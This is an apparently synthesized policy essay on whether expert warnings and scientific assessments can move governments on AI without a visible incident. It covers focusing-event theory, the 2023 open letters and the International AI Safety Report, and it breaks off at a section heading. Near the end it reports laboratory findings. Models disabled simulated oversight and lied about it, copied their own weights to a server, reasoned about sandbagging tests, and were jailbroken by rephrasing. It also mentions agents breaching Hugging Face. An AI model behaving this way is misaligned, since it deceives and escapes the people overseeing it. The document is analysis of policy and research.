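# Can expert warnings and scientific assessments move governments on AI without a visible incident?

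## What a visible incident does for policy, and what a warning would have to replace

Governments have written many of their safety rules for dangerous technologies, including oil tankers and nuclear reactors, after an accident. Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far caused no accident on that scale. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and expert panels have warned in open letters and long reports that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could help people build weapons. They have also warned of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot readily stop it. Many of them expect governments to take few burdensome measures until a disaster happens. Whether they are right depends on what a disaster adds to policymaking and how much of that a warning could provide instead.

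### Events and documents

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. He described three mostly separate streams: problems that compete for attention, policies that specialists have developed as solutions, and politics (elections, interest groups and the national mood). Change becomes possible when somebody joins the three during a short "window". According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), officials may come to see a situation as a problem through public feedback on existing programs or through a major event.

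Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on, and things that happened to policymakers personally. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed it. In Birkland's definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, it concentrates that harm on a place or a community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) presents both definitions. A focusing event, then, is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. A standard example is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

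People who work on AI risk more often speak of a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to show a danger but small enough to leave time to respond. A possible example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorization. Some writers define the term by its effect. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning shot convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. That definition can't be used to test whether convincing warning shots persuade policymakers, because any that failed to would not count as convincing. Birkland's word "potential" avoids this problem because it lets an observer describe an event before looking at its effects.

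The alternatives to an incident are mostly documents. A consensus statement is a short claim or demand that experts sign to show they agree, such as the sentence on extinction risk that AI researchers and executives signed in 2023. A scientific assessment is a long review of the evidence by appointed experts under a government mandate. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are the best known, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which has a section on making policy "beyond observed harms", is a smaller one about AI. In a capability disclosure, a developer announces, before any harm occurs, that its model can do something dangerous, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its Mythos model. An insider warning comes from current or former employees of AI companies.

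### Five things an incident can do

An incident can draw attention, change how likely people think a danger is, show who was harmed and who was responsible, make inaction damaging for officials, and give opponents a shared set of facts.

Incidents are best known for drawing attention. Kingdon wrote that disasters can "bowl over" whatever else is on the agenda. Much of their force comes from journalists, who want vivid pictures and sympathetic victims. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues that the *Exxon Valdez* mattered so much partly because broadcasters could by then send images of a blackened wilderness across the country in real time. An open letter has signatures but no such pictures. It also falls outside Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which excludes anything that interested parties plan in advance, such as a protest rally. Kingdon's looser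 definition would include a letter as a symbol, but he thought symbols mostly reinforce what people already vaguely sense. Even real disasters have less effect than Kingdon's metaphor suggests. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which one-off events tended not to open policy windows, which opened instead as experience with a problem accumulated. That gives some hope to experts who publish the same warning year after year.

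An assessment may be a better guide than an accident to how likely a harm is. One accident proves that a harm can happen but is poor evidence of how often it will. An assessment can cover the whole record, including trends that haven't hurt anyone yet. Kingdon's theory allows for policy windows that open without an event, since a change in an indicator such as the crime rate can be enough. DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp division between indicators and events, because when cases mounted within months, as in the swine flu of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the effect was close to that of a sudden disaster.

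Evidence on paper may not move skeptics far enough to make a government act. The same essay that defines a convincing warning shot cites a forecasting study by Philip Tetlock, which brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The finding most relevant to their disagreement would be an evaluation group discovering an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. That discovery would lead the skeptics to raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Despite this tenfold rise, a busy government could still decide to put off acting on a 1% risk.

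After an oil spill, a court can deal with both the shipowner and the damaged coast. A warning about future harm has no victim yet. Once there is a victim, politicians can apply familiar principles. At a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face breach, Senator Josh Hawley argued for liability with the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In a capability disclosure, the developer names itself as the party responsible for the model, but there is still no victim.

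Officials seldom suffer consequences for ignoring a report, though they may after a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues note that those responsible can shift the blame from human failing to chance by claiming that nobody could have foreseen the event. A published warning weakens that defense. But it will influence officials before a disaster only if they already fear one, and most can reasonably hope to have left office by the time it happens.

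The remaining function is to establish shared facts, which incidents do poorly. The 2019 paper argues that large events become symbols, and that each side gives the symbol the meaning that suits its goals. This revises Birkland's earlier work, which implied that an event in a definite place and time narrows the argument about causes and remedies. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, different countries reached different conclusions about nuclear power. School shootings in the United States dominate the agenda but do not often change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Soon after the Hugging Face breach became public, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that its real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. An assessment with authors from many countries and a mandate from the governments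 that will have to use it could plausibly establish shared facts better than an incident does, provided that both sides trust the authors.

### Incidents that nobody outside can see

Expert warnings and assessments are least able to assign blame or create consequences for officials. An incident can do both only if people outside the organization involved learn of it, and with AI they may not.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected the radiation, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Swedish pressure. A failure inside an AI company produces no physical signal that outsiders can measure. Developers test models before releasing them, and if a model tried to copy itself to another server during those tests, the evidence would be in the company's own logs. However serious, such an episode would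 not meet Birkland's definition, which requires that policymakers and the public find out at the same time. Even after release, some incidents could stay hidden. If someone used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, proving the chatbot's role might depend on chat records that the company had not kept.

Several proposals aim to make such incidents visible. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers define beforehand which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The agency would then contain the incident and strengthen defenses. The reporting threshold is deliberately low, so a provider would report any event that weakens a claim in its "national security case" for the system, whether or not it harmed anyone. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026)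 points out that other sectors already have tested methods for reporting near-misses, triggering a response before harm occurs, and counting related failures together, while AI governance is only now facing these problems. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has designed a framework for tracking signs of loss of control and reporting them to policymakers, which its researchers describe in IST's *Q&A*.

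If these schemes worked, a government would learn of a near-miss from a report, with no pictures and perhaps no public victim. The report's effect would depend on the same things as that of any other expert warning. Without such schemes, officials face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late, without access to some of the existing evidence.

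### The dispute over warning shots

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long written on AI risk, told NDTV in 2026 that the head of a leading AI company regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* gives the same account, also from Russell, so the evidence is one person's memory of a private conversation. The executive also has an interest in believing that only governments can act and that only a catastrophe will move them, because, according to this account, a company that held back its next system until it had solved the control problem would go out of business.

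Chernobyl supports part of the claim. Within five months of the accident, states had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on assistance. They could act this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had the Soviet Union as a member and had experience drafting treaties. Neither convention required anyone to close a reactor. After Fukushima, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, states agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

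Others doubt that warning shots would do much at all. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used pandemic policy as the example. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to a 2025 book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that COVID-19 killed millions and a laboratory leak was a live hypothesis, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unfettered around the world. This example is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because scientists never settled where the virus came from. The companion's other example is harder to dismiss. The United States responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 by toppling a largely unrelated government in Iraq, because some officials already wanted to do so. What people had prepared beforehand shaped the response. Birkland reaches a similar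 conclusion from studying ordinary disasters, which can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves.

Another difficulty, peculiar to AI, is that a disaster people survive and contain will probably come from a fairly weak system. Developers could then blame the system's limited ability or its user's malice, and say that the remedy is a more capable model.

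Some campaigners for a pause in AI development add that people need to already understand the risks to recognize a warning shot. Suppose an AI that ran intensive-care equipment killed patients in several hospitals. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a bad software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest. These campaigners conclude that they have to persuade people before any incident, and that this work is the same whether or not one ever happens.

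*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a different doubt, about whether an incident would slow the developers themselves. In its game-theory model, each developer compares the payoff from leading the race with the payoff from following, and the tipping point is where the two are equal. A disaster would hurt leader and follower alike, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. A warning shot that convinces everyone a disaster would be worse than they thought therefore doesn't move the tipping point, and it speeds up a developer that believes itself safer than its rival. The result assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. In this model, an incident can slow the race only through government, by being severe enough to make regulators impose liability, which would change the payoffs.

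Some AI safety writers argued more hopefully in 2026 that governments don't need a disaster before they act. Past politicians could wait for one because their own lives were not at stake, but an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, leaders included, and might come with no smaller disaster first. Once leaders understand this, the writers expect them to treat it like a possible war, much as governments recognized the power of nuclear weapons before the first detonation. The nuclear comparison needs some caution, because the governments that acted on physicists' calculations alone did so by building the bomb. Fear for their own lives gives leaders a motive to stop a technology only if they expect rivals to stop too.

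The most common objection to this reply is psychological. Vivid experience shapes most people's beliefs more than argument does, and a leader can accept an argument about extinction without feeling any urgency. Sputnik is an example. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that by 1957 most Americans were vaguely aware that the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and had tested an intercontinental missile, but none of this had registered deeply. The public became frightened when the Soviet Union launched a satellite, even though an American admiral dismissed it as a hunk of iron. Sputnik hurt nobody, but it demonstrated a capability in a way anyone could understand. This suggests that vividness matters more than casualties, and that disclosing a capability might sometimes be vivid enough to create urgency. The United States responded with a space race, so a vivid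 demonstration can also lead a government to speed up its own development.

### Steps of government response, and three tests of cause

"Governments acted" can mean a speech or a ban. The steps below run in rising order of cost to those regulated.

| Step | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public words | Speeches, hearings, declarations | The declaration of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park |
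| New institutions | Bodies that study or monitor the risk | National AI safety institutes |
| Voluntary commitments | Company promises without legal penalties | Pledges to test models before release |
| Binding law | Legal duties, with penalties for breach | The European Union's AI Act |
| Enforced restraint | Limits or bans on the activity itself, with checks | The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals |

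When a measure follows a warning, three tests help to show whether the warning had a part in it.

The timing test is whether the measure came after the warning and reasonably soon. Birkland looks for the effects of an event in the following two years, while allowing that some fade sooner and others take much longer. Two years may be too short a period for judging a scientific assessment. DeLeo and colleagues used 25 years of data partly because policy dynamics often take a decade or more to appear.

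Citation in official texts, such as a law's preamble, a committee report or a minister's letter, is more direct evidence. But it can overstate a document's influence, because officials also cite experts to support what they had already decided.

Searching for rival causes is the hardest of the three. An election, a lobbying campaign or an incident may explain the measure as well as the warning does, and sometimes several of these occur together. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to bolster an inquiry into the breach. Nobody can say how far the inquiry would have gone with only the warnings or only the breach.

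The same tests apply to incidents, including the textbook example, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about seventeen months after the spill, which satisfies the test of timing. But legislators had been deadlocked over oil-spill bills for years before it, so the spill explains the law's timing better than its contents.

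## The 2023 open letters: the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofits published appeals about advanced AI two months apart. The pause letter asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none of the leading companies did. The statement on extinction risk made a less specific request, and the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission both cited it in major speeches that fall.

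### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also asked policymakers for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of powerful models and large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

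Staff at the institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, wrote the text in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Hendrix (2023) counted more than 1,000 early signatories, including Elon Musk, who also funded and advised the institute. The total later passed 31,000. Few signatories worked at the leading AI companies. The list was unreliable at first because somebody shared the letter on social media before its release date and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed.

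Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. The institute answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. The US government adopted a computing threshold later that year but did not impose a pause.

Governments showed no interest in a moratorium. On the day the letter made headlines, Britain published a policy paper that promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop them. The institute had also hoped to direct political will toward its other requests.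 It cited UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, which had used the letter to press member states on AI ethics.

### Twenty-two words

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by that day, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely. Neither the third winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, nor any other Meta leader signed. The signatories also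 included professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia and a US congressman. This time the organizers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence because it could draw broader agreement than a letter. The signatories differed over which dangers mattered most and what to do about them. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". He also told Fortune that longer texts give people small details to object to. The Fortune article, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), compared the two appeals.

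The center also wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously, as it explained in a preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*. Hendrycks said that many people in the field voiced such concerns only in private, and that even insiders believed there were just a handful of "doomers". Researchers who are concerned but think few others are have good reason to keep quiet. A public list of names removes that reason, even if it changes no one's mind about the risk itself.

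The extinction statement was short enough to win over company leaders who had not signed the pause letter in March. Altman, who had asked for more nuance, signed the one-sentence statement even though it had less. Meyer's explanation was that the statement made the technology sound powerful without committing its makers to anything. Other critics suspected that the companies wanted regulation on favorable terms.

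However, the one-sentence statement gave officials no instructions. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it did not say what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do so. An AI professor, writing in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, objected that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that the statement should have explained how extinction could happen. The futurist Daniel Jeffries dismissed it as a status game in a tweet quoted in InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*: "Looks good. Costs nothing." The tweet fairly describes the commitments involved, but it is unusual for chief executives to tell the public that their own industry's product could end humanity, and politicians soon cited the fact that they had.

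### From a tweet to a summit

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", as STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported. In June, Sunak appeared alongside Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had signed the statement. By then Britain planned to host a summit in the autumn, and Sunak wanted a global AI regulator to be based in the country, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

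Sunak made the fullest use of the statement on October 26, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), where he quoted it in full. He argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warn of these risks. He also told the public not to lose sleep and acknowledged that some experts thought loss of control would never happen. He declined to "rush to regulate" because, he said, nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain would instead set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The statement was general enough to be compatible with this approach and almost any other.

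Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also pointed to who had signed. At a G20 meeting on September 10, she called it "telling" that even the makers of AI wanted political leaders to regulate, according to the *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023). ANSA (2023) reported that three days later, in her annual address to the European Parliament, she recalled the warning from hundreds of developers and academics and proposed a global panel on AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Commission had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, so the statement on extinction risk gave her an argument more for international action than for European law.

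The White House was initially less receptive. On March 30 a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, about a prediction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that superhuman AI would kill everyone on Earth. She laughed, repeated that the administration had "a comprehensive process in place", and thanked the reporter "for the drama". The organizers of the May statement later described her as laughing at the idea of extinction. The exchange in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* suggests that she was laughing at least partly at the reporter's delivery. A few days later President Biden said that whether AI was dangerous "remains to be seen" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'*).

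On June 1 Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that leading scientists had visited the Oval Office and that some were "very worried" AI could overtake human thinking and planning (reported by Fox News). In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models before release, share information about risks and develop watermarks. Meta's leaders had not signed the May statement on extinction risk, so companies evidently did not have to endorse it to join.

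Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 went further by imposing binding duties. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry, to make companies report large training runs and their safety test results to the government. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any model known at the time had used. Companies could still train and release any model they liked, provided they reported it.

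Two days later the summit opened at Bletchley Park. The governments present, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety. Several Western governments and leading companies agreed to work together on testing models before release.

### The reversal

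Safety was still a main topic at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order's reporting duty, the only legal obligation on frontier AI developers among these British and US responses, had lasted less than fifteen months.

The French government called its February 2025 summit the AI *Action* Summit and gave much of it to investment and adoption. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India's summit a year later had "impact" in its title and focused on access and development. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's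 name. Both bodies survived and continued to test models, which suggests that a new institution with staff and expertise is harder to undo than an order or a summit agenda.

The table sets the main requests in the pause letter beside what Britain and the United States did.

| Request in the pause letter | Closest response in 2023 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, by moratorium if necessary | None | None |
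| Safety protocols with outside audits | Voluntary testing by companies and government institutes | Testing continued, under institutes with new names |
| Tracking of powerful models and computing clusters | US duty to report the largest training runs and clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| New regulators for AI | Institutes without regulatory powers | No dedicated frontier AI regulator in either country |
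| Liability for AI-caused harm | No new national law | No new national law |

The success of the May statement is harder to judge. For some months governments did treat extinction risk as a subject for prime ministers and presidents, but they never gave it anything like the money, staff or law that they devote to nuclear weapons or pandemics.

### Did the letters cause the response?

The timing fits the idea that the pause letter influenced governments, but some of the change credited to the May statement came before it. The company commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley summit all came within about seven months of the pause letter, well inside the two years that Birkland allows for the effects of a disaster. On May 24, six days before the statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and discussed "existential threats" with them, according to the UK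 Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Britain by then had a taskforce on AI models with £100 million in initial funding. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* cited a new US research plan that called for work on "existential risk" as evidence that Washington's position had changed, but the White House had published that plan on May 23. The pause letter preceded all of these and may have contributed, but the May statement cannot have caused them. The statement's release also coincided with a US–EU meeting in Sweden at which officials expected to discuss AI rules, as DW reported.

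Leaders' citations give firmer evidence of the letters' influence. Sunak and von der Leyen both pointed to who had signed the statement, and Sunak explicitly gave the developers' warnings as a reason to act. He could not have made that argument if the company heads had refused to sign, so the statement's brevity, which made it easier to sign, helped produce something politicians valued. Neither leader endorsed a pause. Biden credited scientists he had met in person, and his executive order cites neither letter.

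The main rival explanation is ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in November 2022. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simple causal chain in which ChatGPT drew interest and investment into AI, development sped up, and fear of extinction followed. The argument concerns industry hype, but it also applies to governments. Among news reports at the time, LBC's *'Guardrails' will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* tied growing concern in Britain to the chatbot's prominence, and The Peninsula's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI* (2023) traced leaders' worries to ChatGPT and image generators. Like Sputnik, ChatGPT made a new capability vivid without a disaster. An open letter about AI a year earlier would have reached ministers who had never used a chatbot of this kind.

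The release of ChatGPT explains why governments paid attention to AI in 2023, but it explains less well why they talked about extinction. LBC's May report on Sunak's plans listed disinformation and threats to jobs, concerns that a fluent but error-prone chatbot would naturally raise. The White House's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered safe systems, discrimination, privacy, explanations and access to a human. By the fall of 2023, Sunak was warning that humanity could lose control of AI completely. Expert warnings are the most likely source of that added concern. It is much harder to separate the influence of the two letters from that of Hinton's resignation or private meetings, because many of the same people were involved in all of them.

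The 2025 reversal of US policy complicates both explanations. It followed an election, at a time when ChatGPT was still gaining users and the leading signatories had not retracted their warnings. In Kingdon's terms, the politics had changed while the problem remained. Most of the response had depended on executive discretion and company goodwill, so a new president could discard its most important part without a vote in Congress.

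### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics thought the letters had moved governments in the wrong direction. In a tweet quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, the computational linguist Emily Bender compared the warnings to a trick in which "AI bros" shout about a monster to divert attention from data theft, energy use and bias. A June 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

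The Future of Life Institute replied that the two kinds of concern were not mutually exclusive. The list of dangers in its letter began with propaganda and lost jobs, and the first work in its footnotes was a paper by Bender and colleagues on the harms of language models. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a center for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, answered Nature more combatively. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He used commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude ceiling for acceptable risk. Anyone who wants to set the extinction question aside therefore needs to be extremely sure, and Price doubted that Nature's editors had grounds to be. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it does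 not settle how a government should divide a budget, and Price accepts that finite time and money force choices.

Whether extinction talk crowds out other concerns is partly an empirical question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison. Participants then rated how capable AI was of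 causing various outcomes. The second and third experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. If the critics were right, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

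The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi concluded they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

Their result answers the claim about public opinion better than the claim about governments, because a citizen can worry about two risks at once more easily than a legislature can pass two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas and allocate funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The policies of 2023 offer only rough evidence on this. Biden's order had sections on discrimination, privacy and workers as well as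 dangerous models, and Sunak gave the safety institute a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The Bletchley summit focused on frontier models, which fits the critics' account better.

### The appeals of 2025

After the reversal, campaigners returned with more demanding texts. The Global Call for AI Red Lines was published on September 22, 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly. Its more than 200 prominent initial signatories included Nobel laureates, former heads of state, Hinton, Bengio and a few senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. Governments would choose the limits, though the organizers suggested examples such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and preventing systems from copying themselves without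 human approval.

The Future of Life Institute followed in October with the Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The statement called for a prohibition on developing it until there was both broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It demanded much more than the pause letter because the prohibition had no end date, whereas the pause was for six months. It also drew broader support. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 early signatures and described the coalition as bipartisan. Signatories ranged from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The count on the institute's website later exceeded 134,000, about four times the pause letter's.

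The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one. Across these appeals, company leaders signed only texts that required nothing of them, not those that would have stopped their work. This matters for influence because Sunak and von der Leyen had both emphasized that the makers of AI were among those giving the warning.

Governments did little in response to either appeal. Two days after the red lines call, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The UN did launch a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI the same week, but member states had agreed to both in August, before the call appeared. By mid-2026, governments had neither agreed on enforceable red lines nor prohibited the development of superintelligence.

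## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations scientific panel

Governments kept one promise from Bletchley Park, to back an international scientific report on AI safety, even after safety was no longer at the top of summit agendas. The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim version in 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. That same month, the United Nations appointed a scientific panel on AI. Unlike the people behind the open letters, these experts set out their evidence at length and make no requests of governments.

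### How the Report is made

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the writing process. More than 30 people write the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior academic advisers, civil society groups, companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) and an Expert Advisory Panel. The writers decide which comments to accept.

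Governments take part in the Report through its advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member, according to Bengio and colleagues. The list includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Members give technical feedback but have no vote on the text, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The writers' freedom protects the Report from being watered down in negotiations, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings.

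The writers may describe a policy and the evidence for it but may not recommend it. This rule makes it easier for people who disagree about policy to work on the same document, and their joint involvement makes its findings harder for either side to dismiss. The 2026 writing group includes Stephen Casper, who has argued that calls for more evidence often serve to delay regulation, and Rishi Bommasani, the first author of one of the articles Casper criticized. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement on extinction risk, and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of a book that dismisses attempts to put a probability on such risks.

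The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the science there is least developed, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Since a yearly report in this field goes out of date quickly, the team issued two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. Even so, the February 2026 edition draws only on evidence published before December 2025.

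### What the February 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly or impossible. They concluded that the systems of late 2025 could not cause such a loss. To do so, a system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability. People would also have to deploy it somewhere it could do damage, for example with permission to run code on a cloud computing platform.

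Researchers had seen early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratories. When they told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In one study a model copied files to a new server after being told they were its own code and weights (the numbers that define a trained model). But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

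An AI system can develop a tendency to misbehave without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended, and nothing in its training had exposed the difference.

The evidence on misuse was firmer. Criminals and groups associated with states were already using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in another an agent placed among the top 5% of teams, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. On biological weapons, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could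 not rule out that the models would help a novice. This does not show that the models would help. Someone who wants a weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill, and it was uncertain how much those needs hold people back.

Safeguards had improved, but users could still get some harmful answers by rephrasing a request, sometimes just by putting it in the past tense, or by splitting it into small steps. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks. Most of these commitments were voluntary, and there was little evidence of how well they worked.

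Models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, which is the most awkward finding for anyone hoping that science can move governments without an accident. OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning, readable by evaluators, about whether to sabotage its own performance in order to get deployed. A model that behaves differently when tested could pass despite having a dangerous ability. Scientific assessments rely heavily on such tests, so their evidence may get worse as AI systems become more capable.

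### The evidence dilemma as an argument

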